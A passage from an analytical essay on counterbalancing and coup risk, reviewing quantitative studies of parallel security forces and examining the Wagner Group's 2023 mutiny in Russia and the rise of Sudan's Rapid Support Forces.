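A researcher who could not see which rulers were in danger would think that new forces more than doubled the risk of a coup. Even a force that reduced the risk could look harmful. If creating one cut the risk from 15 to 10 per cent for rulers in danger and from 3 to 2 per cent for safe ones, the coup rate after a new force would still be over 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in other years.

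De Bruin argues that counterbalancing provokes coup attempts. But, as The Strategy Bridge notes, she acknowledges that her data cannot rule out the alternative that leaders at greater risk are more likely both to counterbalance and to face a coup attempt.

Kyzym (2024), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, provides direct evidence that danger leads to counterbalancing. He asks how dictators manage to divide their armed forces when the army might retaliate, and argues that they are more likely to do it after a failed coup. He tests this with difference-in-differences, which takes the change in counterbalancing after a failed coup and subtracts the change over the same period in comparable countries without one. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the end of the Cold War. He finds a statistically significant but moderate effect,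 and uses Sierra Leone and Turkey to illustrate how it might come about.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed by similar amounts without the failed coups. That might be false if, for example, a ruler was already planning a new guard and officers attempted the coup because they had heard about it. But if Kyzym is right, failed coups help to produce new forces, and a country that has just had one coup attempt may well have another. The first attempt could then lead to both a new force and a second attempt. Comparing only countries with the same recent history of coups would deal with this part of the problem, but not with private warnings that reach the ruler and never appear in a dataset.

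Reverse causation weakens De Bruin's claim that new forces provoke coups more than it weakens the other results, because it could produce the entire pattern. Only militias showed an increased risk, which counts slightly against this explanation, since rulers in danger presumably create presidential guards too. But a ruler who expects trouble soon might choose a militia because he can raise one quickly, in which case militias would be the clearest sign of danger.

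The finding that counterweights do not deter coups is also uncertain, but in the opposite direction. If rulers with counterweights face more danger to begin with, an equal number of coup attempts against rulers with and without them could mean that the counterweights prevented some.

The finding on coup success is more reliable. Rulers in danger are likely to lose more of the coups against them, so if they are the ones who build counterweights, the data may understate the benefit. The data could also overstate it, because a shrewd ruler who builds a guard may also choose good commanders and pay his officers on time, and the estimate would then include the effect of those precautions.

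Powell's result has a similar problem, because rulers often create militias to fight rebels. He controls for conflict in the previous year, but a government may start arming villagers before a rebellion has killed 25 people. The extra force would then appear in the data before the conflict that led to it.

### What the counts measure

Researchers also disagree about how to measure counterbalancing. In his review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann says he would have liked a comparison of old and new measures, especially of how her results for coup success change from one to another. He adds that his own research has left him "unimpressed" with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups. That research, *When to Expect a Coup D'État* (2016), tested 66 proposed causes of coups on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. It used extreme bounds analysis, which repeats an estimate with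 many combinations of other variables to see whether the result holds, and ran more than three million versions.

Gutmann doubts that counterweights prevent coup attempts, which agrees with De Bruin's finding that they do not reduce the number of attempts. His doubts do not contradict her finding that attempts fail more often where rulers have counterweights, although that is the result he most wanted to see checked with other measures.

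De Bruin's findings differ from those of Powell, who found in an earlier study (2012) that a stronger coup-proofing structure reduced the number of coup attempts as well as their success. They used different data on security forces, so they may have been measuring different things, and a direct comparison of their measures might help to settle the disagreement. Without one, the safest conclusion is that counterweights help to defeat coups and that their effect on the number of attempts is unknown.

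A count of forces also doesn't show why a state has them. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) distinguishes counterbalancing from "differentiation", in which a state divides its forces so that each can specialise. India has a low risk of a coup but many separate forces, because it needs heavy units to deter Pakistan and lighter ones to fight insurgents. In a dataset that only counts forces, India would look like a country whose rulers fear their army.

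Dworschak studies defection, which he defines as members of the security forces leaving them to side with an opposition movement. Defection needs less coordination than a coup and often begins far from the capital. Dahl had earlier found that counterbalancing makes major defections more likely, because it creates grievances and makes soldiers harder to monitor. Lutscher found that defection was more likely at low and high levels of counterbalancing than at medium ones. If he is right, a model that assumes every additional force has the same effect would miss this pattern.

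Dworschak found that differentiation, by contrast, reduces the risk of defection. He argues that soldiers avoid fighting on the losing side, and that specialised forces are better at defeating an uprising. His example is Tunisia under President Habib Bourguiba, where the army's three brigades trained together and a large interior ministry force dealt with unrest. The army resented having to help suppress uprisings in 1978 and 1984 but obeyed.

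His result needs some caution because states that divide their forces for efficiency tend to have little to fear from their soldiers. Low defection may partly reflect that safety rather than the division of labour. The Tunisian army's obedience also did not last, and in 2011, under Bourguiba's successor, it sided with protesters.

Newer datasets describe coups in more detail. Albrecht and Koehler's dataset covers all countries from 1950 to 2017 and separates coups by the rank of the officers who led them. They found that coups led by top officers help preserve authoritarian rule, while successful coups from the lower and middle ranks can bring a regime down and sometimes open the way to democracy. But a colonel in the presidential guard and a colonel in the regular army hold the same rank, and to learn whether parallel forces revolt, we would need to know which of the two led the coup.

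### From an average to a single force

The averages are a useful starting point. If we know only that a ruler has created a counterweight, we can reasonably expect coups against him to fail more often, and worry more that a failed coup will turn into a war. The year after a counterweight is created deserves special attention, whatever the reason for the pattern.

It is much harder to draw conclusions about a particular guard or militia. In Powell's estimates, a second force adds an average of 0.7 percentage points to the yearly risk of civil conflict. The average would be the same whether each such force added 0.7 points or one in ten added 7 points and the rest added nothing. In the latter case, a ruler would need to know whether his own force was one of the dangerous ones, and he could not learn that from country-level figures.

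The studies of coups have a similar gap. An attempted coup counts the same whether the army, the guard or a mixed group of officers launched it, so a rise in attempts after a new force appears does not mean that the new force is disloyal. De Bruin attributes the rise to the regular army's resentment of the new force.

A direct test would involve following each force from year to year and recording whether it revolted. De Bruin's 375 forces would be a good initial sample. Her deployment data could show whether forces revolt more often when they are near the seat of power, one of the five conditions the theory suggests. Her staffing data might help test a second condition, personal loyalty to a commander. The other three would need new research on each force's income, any plans to absorb it and its commander's expectations.

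Even then, revolts might be too rare for firm conclusions. If the average force lasted twenty years, the dataset would contain 7,500 years of service, and thirty revolts in that time would be a rate of 0.4 per cent a year. Thirty cases are not many for separating the effects of five conditions that often occur together. For example, a commander with his own income is also likely to have recruited his own men and to resist a merger.

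Powell's data stop in 2000 and De Bruin's in 2010, so neither includes the 2023 revolts in Russia and Sudan. De Bruin also restricts her argument to traditional military coups in countries where norms against them are relatively weak. Few of the guards, gendarmeries and party militias of the late twentieth century closely resembled Wagner, a private company that recruited in prisons, earned money on several continents and fought abroad for the Russian state.

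## The Wagner Group's march on Moscow, June 2023

The Russian state armed the Wagner Group, which is usually called a private military company, and paid most of its costs. The group began in 2014 as a volunteer battalion in eastern Ukraine, according to RUSI's *Wagner’s March on Moscow Left Unresolved Challenges in its Wake*. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a former convict who had grown rich from catering contracts with the Kremlin, ran the business and recruited the men. Dmitry Utkin, a former special forces commander, commanded them in combat. Private military companies are illegal in Russia, and *Why the Wagner Group Cannot Be Easily Absorbed by the Russian Military* (Marten 2023) points out that Wagner could operate only because President Vladimir Putin allowed it to.

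Wagner's closest partner in the government was the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU set up a department to supervise private military companies and staffed it with special forces veterans, according to Foreign Affairs' *Why Putin Needs Wagner* (2023). From 2015, Wagner trained next door to a GRU brigade at Molkino in southern Russia. Margolin's *The New Russian Mercenary Marketplace* describes leaked records in which a GRU unit appears on the paperwork for Wagner's weapons as early as 2014. The GRU belongs to the General Staff, so part of the armed forces helped arm a company whose owner later spent months insulting the army's leaders.

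Three days after the revolt, Putin said the state had paid Wagner 86.3 billion roubles (about $955 million) in wages and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023, and had allocated another 110.2 billion for insurance, according to Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget*. Putin had a motive to portray the rebels as ungrateful employees, and his claim that the state had "fully funded" Wagner was exaggerated, because the company also made money from gold, timber and guarding oil fields in Africa and Syria. In Sudan it did business with both the army and the Rapid Support Forces. But Margolin judged that these ventures could not cover the cost of Wagner's deployments.

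Wagner became a large army only after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 went badly. The Justice Ministry let Prigozhin recruit in prisons, where he offered convicts a pardon for six months at the front. Modern Diplomacy's *How Putin's Coup-Proofing Measures Have Undermined Russia's War Effort in Ukraine* (2023) gives an estimate of 50,000 men, 40,000 of them released prisoners. The state also supplied modern tanks, artillery and air defence systems (ECFR, *Be prepared*), and the air defences became important during the march in June.

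These men led the assault on Bakhmut, a town in eastern Ukraine that fell to Russia in May 2023. Wagner's commanders sent prison recruits forward in waves that took heavy losses, but they rotated day and night assault teams and had more freedom to make decisions than regular officers. PISM's *Rivalry Flares between the Russian Army and the Wagner Group* gives estimated losses of 20,000 to 30,000. Wagner depended on the Defence Ministry for shells, and Prigozhin accused the ministry of keeping him short. In early May he filmed himself among the bodies of his men, swore at Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, and threatened to leave Bakhmut unless more ammunition arrived. He backed down two days later, saying the military leadership had put General Sergei Surovikin, a former commander of Russia's forces in Ukraine, in charge of his supplies.

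### Counterweight or deniable tool?

Analysts disagree about whether Putin wanted Wagner to check his generals as well as to fight his wars. According to a May 2023 article in Foreign Affairs, he did. Putin had tried for two decades to control the military through ministers he trusted, with little success, and he knew that generals gain power in a long war. On this view, he tolerated Prigozhin's insults because they kept the generals in check. In *Putin Just Learned Why You Don’t Trust Mercenaries*, Barany (2023) also writes that Putin saw Prigozhin as a useful counterweight until shortly before the revolt.

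Four months before the march, Stanovaya (2023) argued in *Man vs. Myth* that Putin had never used Prigozhin to balance the army, because no general was becoming too ambitious. In her account, the front was in trouble and Putin would take help from anyone who offered it. Before that, she wrote, Wagner had been useful because the state could deny involvement in what it did.

Putin's decisions in 2023 fit Stanovaya's account better. In January, after Prigozhin had spent months denouncing Shoigu and Gerasimov, Putin gave Gerasimov command of the war. In June he backed an order that would put Wagner's men under Shoigu's Defense Ministry. If Putin had been relying on Wagner to check the army, he probably would not have backed giving the ministry control of it, though he may have valued Wagner as a check earlier and changed his mind.

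Wagner was also poorly placed to be a counterweight, because its troops were in southern Russia, Ukraine, Syria and Africa, far from the capital. The force Putin built to defend his rule is the National Guard, which he created in 2016 from interior ministry troops and special police. It has about 400,000 members and reports directly to him through Viktor Zolotov, his former bodyguard, as Marten describes in a 2024 memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars. So Wagner was a parallel force but probably never a counterweight. It was a deniable tool that grew into a rival of the Defence Ministry, and its revolt is better evidence of how such forces behave than of whether counterbalancing works.

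### The contract order

Prigozhin's quarrel with the ministry had begun by 2017. The ministry withheld payments amid accusations that he had embezzled from its contracts, and the two sides went to court. In February 2018, hundreds of Wagner's men were killed or wounded when they attacked American special forces and their Kurdish allies in Syria. Russian commanders there told the Americans that the attackers were not theirs, and refused to help Wagner.

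The immediate cause of the revolt was a defence ministry order in June 2023 requiring all volunteer fighters to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July. RUSI explains that from January the government had told state enterprises to set up their own military companies, and that the ministry wanted to control the growing number of units. Prigozhin would become the ministry's subordinate instead of its partner, and he would matter less as the other companies multiplied. Crisis Group's *Assessing the Wagner Group’s Aborted Run on Moscow* concludes that the order would in effect have placed Wagner in the army's regular chain of command.

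Prigozhin refused and said almost none of his fighters would sign. He also lobbied Putin for an exemption, according to Burilkov's *The downfall of Prigozhin*, but Putin sided with the ministry.

Prigozhin's bargaining position was weakening. Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov, two Russian investigative journalists writing for CEPA, point out that he had claimed only Wagner could stop Ukraine's summer offensive. But by his own account his men had left the front by 5 June, and the regular army was holding without them. If he was going to use force to keep his company, waiting would have made it harder.

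### Twenty-four hours in June

On the evening of 23 June, Prigozhin announced a "march for justice" on Telegram. He said that Russian missiles had struck a Wagner camp and killed about 30 of his men. MTV Lebanon's *Wagner Mercenary Leader Prigozhin Defends ‘March on Moscow’* found no evidence for this claim. Crisis Group doubts that anyone could have planned an operation of this size in a day, and American intelligence knew of the preparations beforehand, so the missile strike, if it happened, was probably not the reason for the march.

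By the next morning Wagner held the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, a city of about a million people from which Russia commanded its operations in Ukraine. Wagner had taken the city without firing a shot, according to Fortune (2023). Inside the headquarters Prigozhin sat down with Deputy Defence Minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov and the GRU's first deputy head, Vladimir Alekseyev, who had overseen much of Wagner's growth. Both generals were in effect his hostages. Another Wagner column was already driving north through the Voronezh region towards Moscow.

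Putin called the revolt a betrayal on television that morning and promised to punish those responsible. The FSB, Russia's main security service, opened a criminal case for armed mutiny. Aircraft attacked the column, and Wagner shot down six helicopters and an Il-22M aeroplane, killing at least 13 people. The authorities blocked roads leading to Moscow with buses and lorries, and workers tore up the road surface.

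The column stopped less than 200 kilometres from Moscow. That evening the Kremlin announced an agreement that it credited to Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus. The state would drop the charges and Prigozhin would go to Belarus. His fighters could return to civilian life, sign with the ministry or follow him, according to Janes (2023). Crisis Group finds it hard to believe that Lukashenko arranged this. Other reports credited Alexei Dyumin, a regional governor and former bodyguard of Putin, but Dyumin's office denied it.

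Estimates of how many men took part vary widely. The Conversation (2023) reported that Prigozhin ordered 25,000 troops to march. Chatham House's *Putin has limited options after the Prigozhin mutiny* (2023) put the number at around 10,000, and Burilkov writes that only a minority of some 20,000 fighters followed him.

The highest figure is hard to reconcile with Wagner's losses. If the company had 50,000 men at its peak and lost 20,000 to 30,000 at Bakhmut, it had at most 30,000 left in Ukraine, and many convicts had by then served their six months and gone home. Nearly everyone who remained would have had to join the march. The number who went to Belarus afterwards is only a rough check, because men who marched could also choose to go home. Margolin puts it at up to 4,000, and British military intelligence at 8,000. A total of 10,000 or fewer therefore seems more likely, and some of those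 men stayed in Rostov.

### Why almost nobody fought and nobody joined

The ministry had considerable forces in the region, but Borogan and Soldatov write that only air units received orders to stop the column. National Guard troops moved around the Rostov region but avoided Wagner. Rostov's FSB officers barricaded themselves in their building, and the FSB's operatives inside Wagner did nothing. In Moscow, the FSB called on Wagner's fighters to arrest their leader.

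Borogan and Soldatov think the generals feared misjudging a quarrel between Putin and a favourite. If they fired on Prigozhin and he then made peace with Putin, as he did that evening, Putin might blame them for the bloodshed. Crisis Group adds that Putin had tolerated Prigozhin's tirades for so long that some officers may have wondered, even after Putin's speech, whether Prigozhin still had the Kremlin's approval.

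ECFR puts more weight on commanders' habit of waiting for orders. Prigozhin drove past army, police and FSB bases whose commanders had no clear instructions in the first hours, and doing nothing was their safest choice. *Russia after the Wagner mutiny* (Lassila and Zavadskaya, 2023) traces this habit to a political system that rewards loyalty and punishes initiative. That system had made it hard for officers to conspire against Putin, but it also left them unable to act quickly to defend him.

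Alternatively, officers may have held back because they agreed with Prigozhin. Komin (2023), in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?*, describes a group of senior officers whose careers had prospered under the previous defence minister and stalled under Shoigu. He compares the army's response to a "go slow" strike and notes that the inaction continued after Putin condemned the revolt. Chatham House goes further and says that parts of the intelligence services, the army and the internal security forces must have colluded, since Washington knew of the plan and Putin did not. But officers who heard of the plan may have thought it too far-fetched to report.

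Inaction fits either explanation, but other evidence counts against widespread sympathy. No serving officer joined Wagner, according to ECFR, and no unit defected as a whole, even while Prigozhin held a major headquarters unopposed.

The coordination problem helps to explain this. Prigozhin announced his revolt before he had secured allies, so someone had to be the first to join. Surovikin was the obvious candidate, because Prigozhin had publicly called for him to replace Gerasimov and he had more authority among ordinary officers than anyone else in the leadership. Common Dreams argues that once Surovikin refused, no other general was likely to join. Putin's speech also discouraged officers from joining, since they could no longer claim to be helping the president against a bad minister.

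RUSI also notes that many of Wagner's men worked for the special services as well as for Wagner, and that the factions behind each side had people in the same organisations. Nobody could predict whom these people would obey if shooting began. That uncertainty would have discouraged officers from attacking Wagner as well as from joining it.

The National Guard's behaviour matters most for the theory of counterbalancing, because the Guard was meant to resist armed challenges to Putin. In the south it stood aside. Security forces had reportedly prepared defences around Moscow, and Burilkov writes that the column would have met elite army units as well as the Guard there, but the settlement came before any fighting there. So we do not know whether Putin's counterweight would have worked around Moscow, where he needed it most.

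### What did Prigozhin want?

In an 11-minute recording on 26 June, Prigozhin said that he had marched to prevent Wagner's destruction and to protest against the leadership of the war, and that he never meant to overthrow the government. Many analysts broadly accept this. Borogan and Soldatov call the revolt an attempt to renegotiate a contract, and compare Prigozhin to an Italian mercenary captain who raises his price mid-battle. Burilkov finds that keeping Wagner independent mattered more to Prigozhin than even his feud with Shoigu and Gerasimov. At the Brookings Institution that week, Aydıntaşbaş (2023), in *What is the fallout of Russia’s Wagner rebellion?*, thought infighting among warlords more likely than a coup, while her colleague Steven Heydemann called the revolt an attempted coup.

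War on the Rocks makes the case for treating the march as a coup. Wagner subverted the chain of command, as mutineers do, but it also promised that Russia would soon have a new president. Power in Russia is so concentrated in the presidency that any armed challenge to the system can be called a challenge to Putin, whatever the rebels intended. This argument stretches the idea of a coup too far, because it would make every serious mutiny in a personal dictatorship a coup. The distinction between the two would then no longer indicate what rebels want.

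Komin's theory that Prigozhin was betting on sympathetic officers is more about his method than his aim, so it is compatible with a mutiny to save Wagner. New leadership at the defence ministry could have cancelled the contract order. Well before the march, Prigozhin had said he wanted Mikhail Mizintsev as defence minister and Surovikin as chief of the General Staff. Mizintsev, a general with many former subordinates in the army, had recently left it and become a deputy commander of Wagner.

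Turning back before Moscow is consistent with either a mutiny or a coup, since a mutineer would stop once he had a deal, but a coup leader might also stop when nobody joined him. Prigozhin's choice of targets is somewhat better evidence that it was a mutiny. He seized the headquarters that ran the war, where he could take senior generals hostage, and he kept negotiating while the column drove north. It is also hard to see how he could have ruled. He had no base in the elite, and only 19 per cent of Russians said in a poll just before the revolt that they would support him in a presidential election, a figure that fell to 10 per cent afterwards.

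The most plausible reading is therefore that Prigozhin mutinied to save Wagner by forcing out the ministry's leaders. That was still much more serious than a strike over pay, because an armed column outside Moscow would have let him raise his demands. We cannot know what he would have asked for if a few generals had joined him.

### What became of Wagner

Putin received Prigozhin and Wagner's commanders in the Kremlin on 29 June, five days after promising to punish the rebels. He offered the fighters continued service under Andrei Troshev, Wagner's chief of staff. Prigozhin travelled freely in Russia that summer, and some of his men moved to a camp in Belarus. On 23 August an explosion brought down the private jet carrying him and nine others. Who caused the explosion remains unproven.

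The government then dismantled his network. It removed senior security officials who had been Wagner's patrons, many of them implicated in graft, according to New America's *The Wagner Group Legacy* (2024). Surovikin was reportedly under arrest within days of the revolt. Marten's memo for PONARS Eurasia describes how the state divided up the fighters.

| Part of Wagner | What happened to it | Who controls it |
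|---|---|---|
| Men who went to Belarus | About 8,000 at first; 1,000 left by early 2024 | Probably training Belarusian interior troops on contract |
| Three assault detachments | Joined the National Guard's new Volunteer Corps in December 2023 | The National Guard at home, the Defence Ministry in battle |
| Fighters who joined Akhmat, the force of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov | 170 in October 2023; Kadyrov announced 3,000 more in April 2024 | Kadyrov's commanders, formally within the National Guard |
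| Units in Africa and Syria | Became part of a new Africa Corps with about 2,000 regular soldiers and officers | The GRU, and so the Defence Ministry |

The fighters who went to the National Guard signed contracts with it instead of the ministry, which removed the grievance that had started the revolt. Wagner announced that its structure would stay the same, and its men kept their insignia. They were absorbed on much gentler terms than those of June, after Wagner had lost its leader and most of its power to refuse.

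In Africa the change was slower. The Africa Corps planned to recruit 20,000 men but by mid-2024 was far short of that number. In Mali it had about 1,000 troops, half of Wagner's strength there a year earlier. Wagner announced its departure from Mali in June 2025 and left the Africa Corps in its place. New America sees more continuity than change, because the ministry took over most of Wagner's personnel and methods. A year after the revolt, it was still unclear who controlled Prigozhin's businesses in Africa.

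The National Guard gained Wagner's men, and three days after the march Zolotov announced that it would also receive tanks and other heavy weapons. Quinlivan doubts that police forces work well as counterweights, which may explain the decision. But tanks would also make the Guard more dangerous if it turned on the ruler, and Marten notes that the Guard is Putin's personal creation and that its loyalty after him is uncertain.

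### Fewer parallel forces or more?

Russia has more armed groups than before the revolt, but probably none both as large and as independent as Wagner was. The Jamestown Foundation's *After Prigozhin* lists companies under the Defence Ministry, units raised by regional governors, and formations that belong to state corporations and oligarchs. Some existed before the revolt, such as the gas company Gazprom's units, which Prigozhin mocked as "micro" companies. A law passed in the summer of 2023 let the president order governors to form armed units under the National Guard's supervision.

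Lassila and Zavadskaya interpret this growth as the Kremlin's response to Prigozhin. In their view, many small forces would find it harder to conspire and would compete with one another for the Kremlin's favour. They warn that the policy could weaken the state's monopoly on violence in the long run.

However, many of the new groups are not strictly parallel forces. Redut and Convoy, the two companies that took over much of Wagner's role, take orders from the Defence Ministry, according to another PONARS Eurasia memo, by Zavadskaya and Lassila. The Africa Corps answers to the GRU. The forces still outside the army's command are mostly the National Guard and bodies attached to it, including Akhmat and the governors' units. Putin has therefore spread armed men across more organisations but placed control of them under two, the ministry and the Guard. If those two ever came into conflict, the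 army would face a larger and better-armed rival than Wagner.

### How the case fits the five conditions

Wagner only partly met the condition of having its own income and supplies. It had cash from abroad, but the state paid its wages and the ministry controlled its ammunition. That dependence did not prevent the revolt, because Wagner already held enough tanks, missiles and fuel for a day's march. It would have mattered in a longer fight, and may be one reason Prigozhin settled so quickly. The dependence also provoked him, because each dispute over shells reminded him that Shoigu could cut off his company's supplies. A ruler who restrains a force by controlling its supplies may therefore give its commander another reason to rebel.

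The fighters' personal loyalty to Prigozhin is easier to see. Marten thinks most of the mutineers were former prisoners who owed him their freedom. But that loyalty had limits. Wagner's units in Africa and Syria took no part, and most of the several hundred men in Syria signed with the ministry when Russian and Syrian officers told them to do so or go home. Prigozhin's death provoked little reaction, and many of his men kept working for the state.

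The threat of absorption fits the theory best. It came first, it had a set date, and Prigozhin tried to escape it by other means before he used force. Kadyrov's Akhmat units signed contracts with the ministry when Wagner refused to. Kadyrov gets money and security from ruling Chechnya, so he gave up little by signing. Prigozhin held no office, and without Wagner he would have been left with his catering business and many enemies. A commander's reaction to absorption thus seems to depend on what he would still have afterwards.

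The settlement that ended the march had the same weakness as the contracts Prigozhin had refused. He gave up a column a few hours from Moscow in exchange for an amnesty that nothing could enforce once his men had dispersed. If the state killed him, it broke its promise as soon as it was safe to do so. Even if it didn't kill him, most commanders will assume it did, and the next one who gets that close to the capital may be less willing to turn back.

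Wagner had no troops near Moscow. Rostov is about 1,000 kilometres away, and the drive gave the authorities most of a day to block roads and negotiate. The revolt shows that distance does not prevent a march when the forces along the road stand aside, but in this case the distance probably made a quick seizure of the capital impossible.

On the last condition, some evidence from before the revolt suggests that Prigozhin expected help. He had recruited Mizintsev, praised Surovikin and courted officers who disliked Shoigu. He expected most of the army to let him pass and someone important to join him, but only the first happened. No foreign patron seems to have been involved. Wagner clearly met the condition on absorption, largely met those on personal loyalty and expected passivity, partly met the one on income and did not meet the one on location. This match only weakly supports the conditions,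 because they were partly drawn from revolts like this one.

### Did the war make soldiers loyal?

McMahon and Slantchev's guardianship model predicts fewer coups during a long war, because a new ruler would have to fight the same enemy. Wagner revolted sixteen months into the largest war in Europe since 1945, but the prediction does not apply to Prigozhin if he only wanted to keep his company. The enemy's strength does little to deter a mutineer, because he leaves the ruler in office to fight the war.

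The regular army's conduct fits the model better. Its officers had many complaints about Shoigu and Gerasimov, but none joined the revolt, and the troops at the front kept fighting Ukraine while Wagner held Rostov. In the model, a coup is triggered when a general knows that the enemy is weaker than the ruler believes. This fits Prigozhin less well, because he said publicly that the war was going worse than the ministry admitted. He may not have believed it, but his complaints about ammunition and losses suggest that he did not think the enemy was weak.

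The war also changed what Prigozhin gained from loyalty, which the model treats as fixed from the start. Russia's setbacks in 2022 made him valuable, and the state gave him men, tanks and freedom to act. When the front became steadier in June 2023, the state needed him less and moved to take that freedom away. A force hired to meet an emergency gains less from loyalty as the emergency passes, but it keeps its weapons and experience.

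Combat also creates grievances. Dwyer, who interviewed more than 100 former mutineers for her research on African armies, found that soldiers who had fought often believed the state owed them more because of the risks they had taken. Several showed her scars or medical records to justify their mutinies. Prigozhin made the same argument about the dead of Bakhmut. A long war may therefore make soldiers less likely to overthrow a ruler but more likely to rebel over how he treats them.

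## The war between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces

A quarrel over a merger, like the one behind Prigozhin's one-day revolt, set off a war in Sudan on 15 April 2023 that was still going on in late November 2026. The war is between the Sudanese army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a former militia leader known as Hemedti. GIGA (2024), a research institute in Hamburg, estimated that the army had about 200,000 active personnel and the RSF between 70,000 and 150,000.

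### From Darfur's militias to a presidential force

Sudanese governments have armed militias since the 1980s to fight rebels far from the capital, Khartoum. The militias lived off the land and paid themselves with plunder, which at first looked cheaper than sending the army, according to *Remote-control breakdown*, an April 2017 brief by Small Arms Survey. The army was also reluctant, because its foot soldiers came from the outlying regions and had little interest in fighting for officers from the Nile Valley, according to *The Republic of Kadamol* (Craze and Makawi, 2025).

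In 2003 non-Arab groups in Darfur, in the far west, rebelled against the government of President Omar al-Bashir. Bashir armed landless Arab camel herders, who became known as the Janjaweed, and encouraged them to loot the villages of their opponents. About 300,000 people died of violence, hunger and disease over the next two years. Hemedti, one of the younger Janjaweed commanders, led a six-month rebellion against the government. In 2008 the government made him security adviser to the governor of South Darfur, which gave him good reason to conclude that armed disobedience would be rewarded.

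By 2013 the Darfur militias were mostly fighting one another, and some had attacked state forces. That summer the government created the RSF, largely from militiamen already in the Border Guards, an official force. It placed the RSF under the intelligence service instead of the army. Human Rights Watch's *Men With No Mercy* (2015) reports that the RSF arrived in Darfur in February 2014 with 5,000 to 6,000 men and at least 600 vehicles. Its members carried intelligence service cards that protected them from prosecution. In two campaigns in 2014 and 2015 they burned villages, killed civilians and committed mass rape, often in places that the rebels had already left or never held.

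A decree of April 2016 reportedly moved the RSF directly under the president's office, and in January 2017 parliament passed an RSF Act. The army had supported a law that would give it control of the force, against Hemedti's wishes, but the act was ambiguous. It called the RSF "autonomous" and placed it under both the army and the president as supreme commander. Dabanga's *Draft bill to give Sudanese President sway over RSF militia* adds that the president could appoint the RSF's commander and merge it with the army when required. Hemedti told the press that his men had become "a semi-independent force". Rebels in Darfur correctly called the act the creation of a second parallel army.

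### A guard against the army or a cheap way to fight rebels?

The RSF's main task at first was to fight rebels. Human Rights Watch says the government created it specifically for this. Majak D'Agoôt, a former defence minister of South Sudan, agrees, and argues in *How the Rise of the Rapid Support Forces Sparked Sudan’s Meteoric Descent* that the force later outgrew this function. Its first deployments, to South Kordofan and Darfur, fit this account. The army's aircraft supported it there, and with 6,000 men it could not have acted as a counterweight to the army.

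The government also wanted to regain control of the militiamen. Small Arms Survey writes that officials chose the first recruits from their most disloyal troops, retrained them in central Sudan and posted them away from home. But it also writes in the same brief that officials seem to have picked Hemedti's men because they were the most loyal of the Darfur militias, so the basis for the choice is unclear.

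Bashir's government nevertheless distrusted the army from the beginning. Soon after taking power in 1989, it created a militia, partly as a people's army that could protect it from the regular one. In 2008 the army failed to intercept rebels from Darfur, who drove all the way to the capital before special forces stopped them. Craze and Makawi write that Bashir feared a coup by his own high command when he created the RSF. The RSF's placement under the intelligence service is some evidence of that fear, since a force meant only to support the army against rebels would more naturally have come under the army. But the intelligence chiefs also wanted their own troops, which could explain the decision without any plan by Bashir.

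The evidence for counterbalancing is much stronger after 2016, when the president took direct control of the RSF. Even so, Small Arms Survey wrote in April 2017 that the RSF "may turn into a praetorian guard" against an army coup. Craze and Makawi, writing after the war had begun, say it had already become one, though some of their confidence may be hindsight. Bashir probably built the RSF mainly to fight cheaply in Darfur and then, from about 2016, also used it as a counterweight to the army. By then it had between 10,000 and 20,000 men by one estimate, and more than 30,000 according to its own spokesman. It had operated in Khartoum since 2013, when it violently put down protests in the city.

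From 2013, army officers warned that the RSF might turn on the government, as other militias had. In June 2015 a general who had helped raise the Darfur militias told parliament that using them came "at a high cost". Army and RSF soldiers reportedly fought each other south of Khartoum in November 2016, and Human Rights Watch documented an earlier clash in Darfur.

### Gold, Yemen and recruitment

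Sudan lost three quarters of the value of its oil exports when South Sudan became independent in 2011. Prospectors found gold in Darfur soon afterwards, and it became the country's main source of hard currency. Hemedti eventually defeated and imprisoned Musa Hilal, a rival militia leader, and took over the mines at Jebel Amer in North Darfur. He earned more from taxing the people who dug and traded gold than from digging it.

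Sources disagree about how much the RSF depended on the Dagalo family's businesses, including its gold mines. GIGA describes a force that these businesses financed, with about 50 companies under its management in 2021. Craze and Makawi think gold's importance "has been much overstated". They say the profits from Hemedti's mines went to his family and not to the RSF, whose budget came overwhelmingly from the Sudanese state and from fighting abroad. United Nations experts estimated that mining brought Arab militias $123 million a year between 2010 and 2014, but Small Arms Survey had already pointed out that many civilians shared in the income and that smuggling made any estimate doubtful.

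The foreign contracts began in 2015, when Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) hired Sudanese troops for their war in Yemen. An RSF soldier earned $22,000 for a six-month deployment and about $10,000 more on his return, far more than an army soldier earned in Sudan. At that rate, 5,000 men would have received $160 million for half a year, more than the disputed estimate for a year of gold. Most of this money went to wages rather than weapons, but it drew recruits to Hemedti. The men also brought home Saudi weapons and combat experience. The army's contingent, under Burhan, stayed near the Saudi border and saw no fighting. Both Burhan and Hemedti presented themselves to the Emiratis as Sudan's future ruler.

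Hemedti also profited from the borders. When the European Union began working with Sudan in 2016 to reduce migration, the RSF intercepted migrants on the road to Libya and showed them to foreign television crews. It sold others to Libyan traffickers.

The two forces recruited differently, which kept them apart. According to several of Human Rights Watch's sources, including the general then in charge of the RSF, most early RSF members were Darfuris recruited by Hemedti, many of them from his own clan and related ones. The army relied on conscripts from across the country. A young man from Darfur who joined the RSF therefore owed his job, his wages and perhaps a posting to Yemen to Hemedti, and almost nothing to the army he was supposed to support.

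### Three changes of side

Mass protests against Bashir began in December 2018. On 11 April 2019 the army and the RSF removed him together, though he had kept the RSF as a counterweight to protect him from an army coup. In De Bruin's account, fear of being disbanded normally makes a guard resist a coup, but Hemedti avoided that risk by becoming one of the new rulers. He also helped stop Bashir's intelligence chief from taking charge of the military council that replaced the president.

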